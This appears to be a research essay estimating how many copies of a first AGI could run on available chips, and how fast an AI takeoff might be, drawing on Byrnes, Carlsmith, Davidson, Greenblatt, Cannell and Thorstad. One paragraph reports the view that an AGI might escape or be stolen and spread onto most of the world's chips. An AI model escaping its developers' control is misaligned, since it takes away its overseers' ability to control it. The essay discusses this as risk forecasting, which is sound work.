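A system that takes more compute to train starts out with more copies, because its developer must own more chips to train it. A shorter training run also means more copies, because the same amount of training then takes more chips.

Under the Chinchilla rule, a higher estimate of the brain's computing rate therefore implies that AGI arrives later but starts with more copies. Raising *R* tenfold raises *C* a hundredfold, so the number of copies rises tenfold. With 100 days of training, a system that needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s starts with about 3.5 million copies, and one that needs 10¹⁵ starts with about 35 million. Under the unadjusted lifetime anchor, *C* rises only tenfold, so the number of copies stays the same.

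Davidson's projections for later models follow this pattern. He assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the training data, so the number of copies would rise from 300,000 to 3 million and then 30 million. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expected better algorithms to keep the compute needed to run each copy constant. In that case, a hundred times as much training compute would mean a hundred times as many copies, rather than ten times as many.

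Byrnes describes the other extreme, an AGI that learns as efficiently as a person. Training it takes so little hardware that the same hardware can run only about 70 copies. That isn't enough to transform an economy, so on his view the number of copies depends on how many of the world's other chips the AGI can use.

### Dividing the world's chips

cash and Taylor took a training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP, which Epoch AI had projected as the largest possible before 2030, and spread it over 100 days. That requires 2.3×10²² FLOP/s, or about 23 million H100s running at full speed. The table divides this one supply by different estimates of running compute.

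| Estimate | FLOP/s per copy | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's upper bound | 10¹⁴ | 230 million |
| Carlsmith's best guess | 10¹⁵ | 23 million |
| Five-compartment emulation | 1.4×10¹⁹ | 1,600 |

For a fixed supply of chips, a tenfold error in the estimate of running compute produces a tenfold error in the estimated AGI population, however much compute training took. The estimated number of emulations is also too high, because emulations can't use the chips' fast mode. With ordinary arithmetic, 23 million H100s could run only about 110 emulations.

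Either Byrnes's figure or Carlsmith's would add a workforce comparable to a country's; the United States had about 135 million full-time workers in 2024. The emulations might be fewer than the people driving progress in AI, whose number cash and Taylor put somewhere between thousands and tens of thousands.

Byrnes objected to counting only the hardware of the company that trained the AGI. If the AGI can do any remote job, the company can earn enough from rented chips to outbid everyone else for them. If two companies have AGIs, they will bid against each other, and the chips will run AGIs whichever company wins. He also thought the AGI might escape, be stolen, or be reinvented by competitors. He expected it to be running on most of the world's chips within months, unless its owner held it back.

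cash and Taylor thought this could take longer, because cloud companies have long-term contracts with other customers, and a government might insist on keeping the system on its own machines. One commenter added that the AGI's customers would need time to decide to buy its services. These seem like good reasons to expect a delay, but they don't undermine the argument about bidding, provided each copy is cheap. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a copy keeps one H100 busy for $2 an hour. If it does work worth $100 an hour, its owner can afford to pay 50 times the current rent. An emulation that needs 200,000 chips costs $400,000 an hour at the same rate and would lose the auction to almost anyone. So the running cost affects how many copies fit on a given set of chips and also how many chips the developer can afford to rent.

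### What changes the count

All these figures assume that a copy needs about as many tokens as a person to do the same work. If long reasoning makes it use 1,000 times as many, 23 million copies would do the work of only 23,000 people.

A developer that can't yet afford to train a better model may be able to make up for it by letting a weaker one think for longer. This is a likely way for the first AGI to need a lot of compute to run, and it would mean that AGI arrives sooner but with a smaller workforce. Davidson expected AI systems to first do all human tasks by using huge amounts of running compute, while their combined labour was still smaller than that of people. One commenter suggested that the first transformative system might take all of its developer's hardware. Helm-Burger agreed that the first AGI could use compute very inefficiently, but he expected it to find enough easy efficiency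 improvements to fix this within hours or days.

Memory also reduces the number of copies, because chips often wait for data. cash and Taylor tried to allow for this by starting from measured speeds. An H100 running GPT-4 produces about 256 tokens per second, well below what its arithmetic units could manage. They assumed that a model in 2030 would be a hundred times larger and run a hundred times more slowly:

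102 million H100-equivalents × 2.56 tokens per second ≈ 260 million tokens per second

At 10 tokens per second each, that is 26 million copies. This is close to the figure from Carlsmith's estimate, but partly by coincidence, since the calculation assumes over four times as many chips.

Chip makers are now working on this limit. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new index that measures chips by their memory and communication with other chips as well as their arithmetic. By this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would have underestimated how fast the possible population was growing.

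Running costs have also fallen very quickly. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. That cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on a PhD-level science exam, which cost 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, a smaller model matched that score for 0.04 cents per question, a 750-fold drop. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower but still rapid fall of five- to tenfold a year.

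Costs may not keep falling this fast. DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, neredeyse tarihteki tüm teknolojilerden daha hızlı ucuzluyor*, a Turkish news report on Roodman's study, says the decline began at 66% a quarter and had slowed to 32% two years later. Even at the slower rate, costs fall almost fivefold a year. On some tests, costs also fell in jumps separated by long periods of no change.

If the first AGI were so inefficient that existing chips could do the work of only 23,000 people, a 13-fold fall in running costs over a year would raise this to 300,000, and a fivefold fall to 115,000. These figures assume that the whole fall comes from using less compute, though some of it probably comes from cheaper chips and lower prices. Even so, an expensive first AGI would probably delay a large population of AGIs by a few years at most, unless efficiency stops improving.

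Developers can also spend more on training to make each copy cheaper to run. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* explains that doubling a developer's total compute can therefore more than double its output, because the developer can train a more efficient model and also run more copies.

### How sudden would the change be?

Two forecasts of the takeoff describe progress that is continuous but very fast. Davidson modelled it in 2023 by tracking how much compute AI needs and how much is available. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and to become far better than people within another year. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argue that a laboratory with AI that could replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000-fold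 and might have vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

Byrnes expects an even more sudden change. In 2025 he argued that within two years, a small group could go from a method that hardly anybody takes seriously to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at nearly everything. He thinks that research might take between zero and 30 person-years, compared with the millions that the AI 2027 scenario assumes. He also thinks researchers could train such a system on about ten H100s in a couple of weeks, and that the world will by then have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies.

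His argument doesn't depend on AI improving itself. He compares the new system to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch by playing against itself. Getting it to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, and very little more took it far beyond any person. He expects that once somebody finds the brain's basic learning algorithm, more speed, more artificial neurons and more copies will be enough to take the new system far beyond people too.

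He also thinks neuroscience has built up its own overhang of some 100,000 papers about the brain's details. People can't make much use of these papers without a framework, but once they have one, they could quickly add whatever tricks they had missed. If he is right, the brain's slow chemistry could delay the first AGI but hardly delay its successors. However, a framework wouldn't supply measurements that the papers lack, such as those of the brain's update rules in natural conditions.

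Greenblatt expects a slower takeoff than this because researchers should get weaker, incomplete versions of a powerful new method before the complete one. Developers could also combine the method with language models, even if language models alone can't become AGI. The method would then improve existing products over several years instead of appearing all at once.

Byrnes answers that an incomplete version will attract little money or attention unless it does something language models can't, which gets harder as they improve. He also argues that a gradual takeoff would need some obstacle that takes years to remove after the new method becomes useful, and he can't think of one. But he concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make somebody very rich.

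One possible obstacle is the slow feedback in work like running a company. An AGI that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't have to found five million companies to learn what works, but however fast it thought, it would still have to wait for customers, suppliers and experiments. Slow feedback makes a sudden jump across the whole economy less likely, though one could still happen in research or programming.

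### Can AI speed up AI research without more chips?

Millions of AGIs could work on AI research. Whether this makes progress faster and faster depends partly on how much that research relies on compute for experiments.

AIs that do research use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that a laboratory limited by how many experiments it can run should therefore run no copies of an AI whose ideas are only as good as those of the best human researchers. The essay's guess that laboratories use about 10% of their compute for experiments is far below what OpenAI's 2024 spending implies. More importantly, the argument depends on how much compute each copy needs to run. If a copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, one H100 can run ten, and a laboratory could run 10,000 copies on 1,000 chips. The copies would only have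 to make the remaining experiments slightly better to justify taking those chips.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* finds that the fixed supply of compute for experiments and the months it takes to train each new model would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating. Systems that could fully automate AI development might then produce much better ones within months, on the same hardware.

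Greenblatt and Mallen discuss the same possibility, and Greenblatt gives it about a 50% chance of being feasible. He estimates that AI algorithms have been getting three to four times more efficient each year, while research labour has grown 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. He also guesses that researchers with a tenth of the compute would work about 2.5 times more slowly, which makes research effort proportional to labour^0.6 × compute^0.4. A rough calculation with these inputs shows how close the question is:

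1. Research effort has grown by 1.6^0.6 × 4^0.4 ≈ 2.3 times a year, or about 1.2 doublings.
2. Algorithms have become about 3.5 times more efficient a year, or 1.8 doublings, so each doubling of effort has brought about 1.5 doublings of efficiency.
3. If compute stays fixed, doubling the labour gives only 0.6 doublings of effort, which brings 0.9 doublings of efficiency.
4. Greenblatt guesses that each doubling of efficiency increases the work AIs can do on the same chips by 1.1 doublings. One doubling of labour therefore leads to 0.9 × 1.1 ≈ 1 more doubling.

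Progress accelerates if the result is above 1, because each doubling then takes less time than the one before, and slows down if it is below 1. Yearly progress of threefold instead of 3.5-fold gives about 0.87, and fourfold gives about 1.09. If compute matters as much as labour, the result falls to about 0.75. Greenblatt's own estimate leans slightly towards acceleration, but small changes in uncertain inputs can turn that into a slowdown.

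The brain's FLOP/s doesn't appear in this calculation. It affects the running cost of an AGI, and therefore how many AI researchers there are at the start and how many chips they take away from experiments, but whether their progress then accelerates depends on how research responds to more labour.

A commenter objected that labour, hardware and algorithms have always grown together, and saw no reason why algorithms should suddenly start growing faster than the other two. This worry is reasonable, because nobody has observed what happens when labour grows a thousandfold and compute doesn't. Byrnes replied in part that progress in language models depends on compute and data in ways that progress in a brain-like system would not.

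If better algorithms aren't enough, developers will need more chips. Greenblatt and Mallen note that when they wrote, AI chips took up only about 15% of the most advanced production at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. Redirecting the rest could have raised the supply of AI chips about sixfold without a new factory. Any further increase would require new factories, which take a long time to build. Building them would slow the takeoff and make it more visible to everyone else.

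### Is there room for much improvement?

*Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (Cannell, 2023) gives a different reason to doubt a sudden jump. Yudkowsky had argued that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than physics requires, which would leave AI much room to improve. Cannell thinks the brain is close to the best that any conventional computer could do with the same energy. He also sees intelligence as mostly a product of the compute spent on training, not of a clever algorithm that a system could keep rewriting. He therefore predicted that AGI would take about as much training compute as GPT-4, and that superintelligence would take far more.

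Several commenters replied that developers can build something bigger. A jet may use more energy per mile than a bird, but it is faster and carries passengers. Cannell accepted that energy would not tightly limit early AGI. Brain-level efficiency would also be enough for a large population, since 23 million AGIs using 20 watts each, as a brain does, would need 460 megawatts, which one large power station can supply. Cannell's argument is a reason to doubt that a single system could make itself a million times more efficient, but the developer could still run millions of copies.

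In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) questions whether intelligence could keep growing rapidly. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Between 1971 and 2014, for example, the productivity of research on computer chips fell 18-fold, and the industry kept up its progress only by spending much more. A single slow step can also limit a whole process. If the steps that take nine-tenths of the time become instantaneous, the process is only ten times faster. And in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

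Thorstad applies these doubts to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that the first emulation could soon lead to superintelligence. He agrees that engineers might quickly make the first emulation faster and then emulate other people, but he sees no reason to think such improvements would continue for long. He also finds no evidence for Bostrom's suggestion that one clever insight could produce superintelligence. Byrnes offers some evidence for a similar claim by pointing to how much people have invented with one brain design. This shows that a powerful learning algorithm exists, but it doesn't show that AI will go from weak to superhuman within two years of somebody finding it.

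Thorstad's doubts about software look weaker than they did in 2024. He suggested that algorithms might already be close to the best achievable, but since then developers have kept making the same performance many times cheaper each year. His other points are still good reasons to doubt that progress would accelerate without limit, but they are much weaker as objections to a compute overhang, which doesn't depend on sustained acceleration. If 23 million copies of a system that can do skilled work start running within a year, the world changes quickly even if none of them becomes more intelligent.
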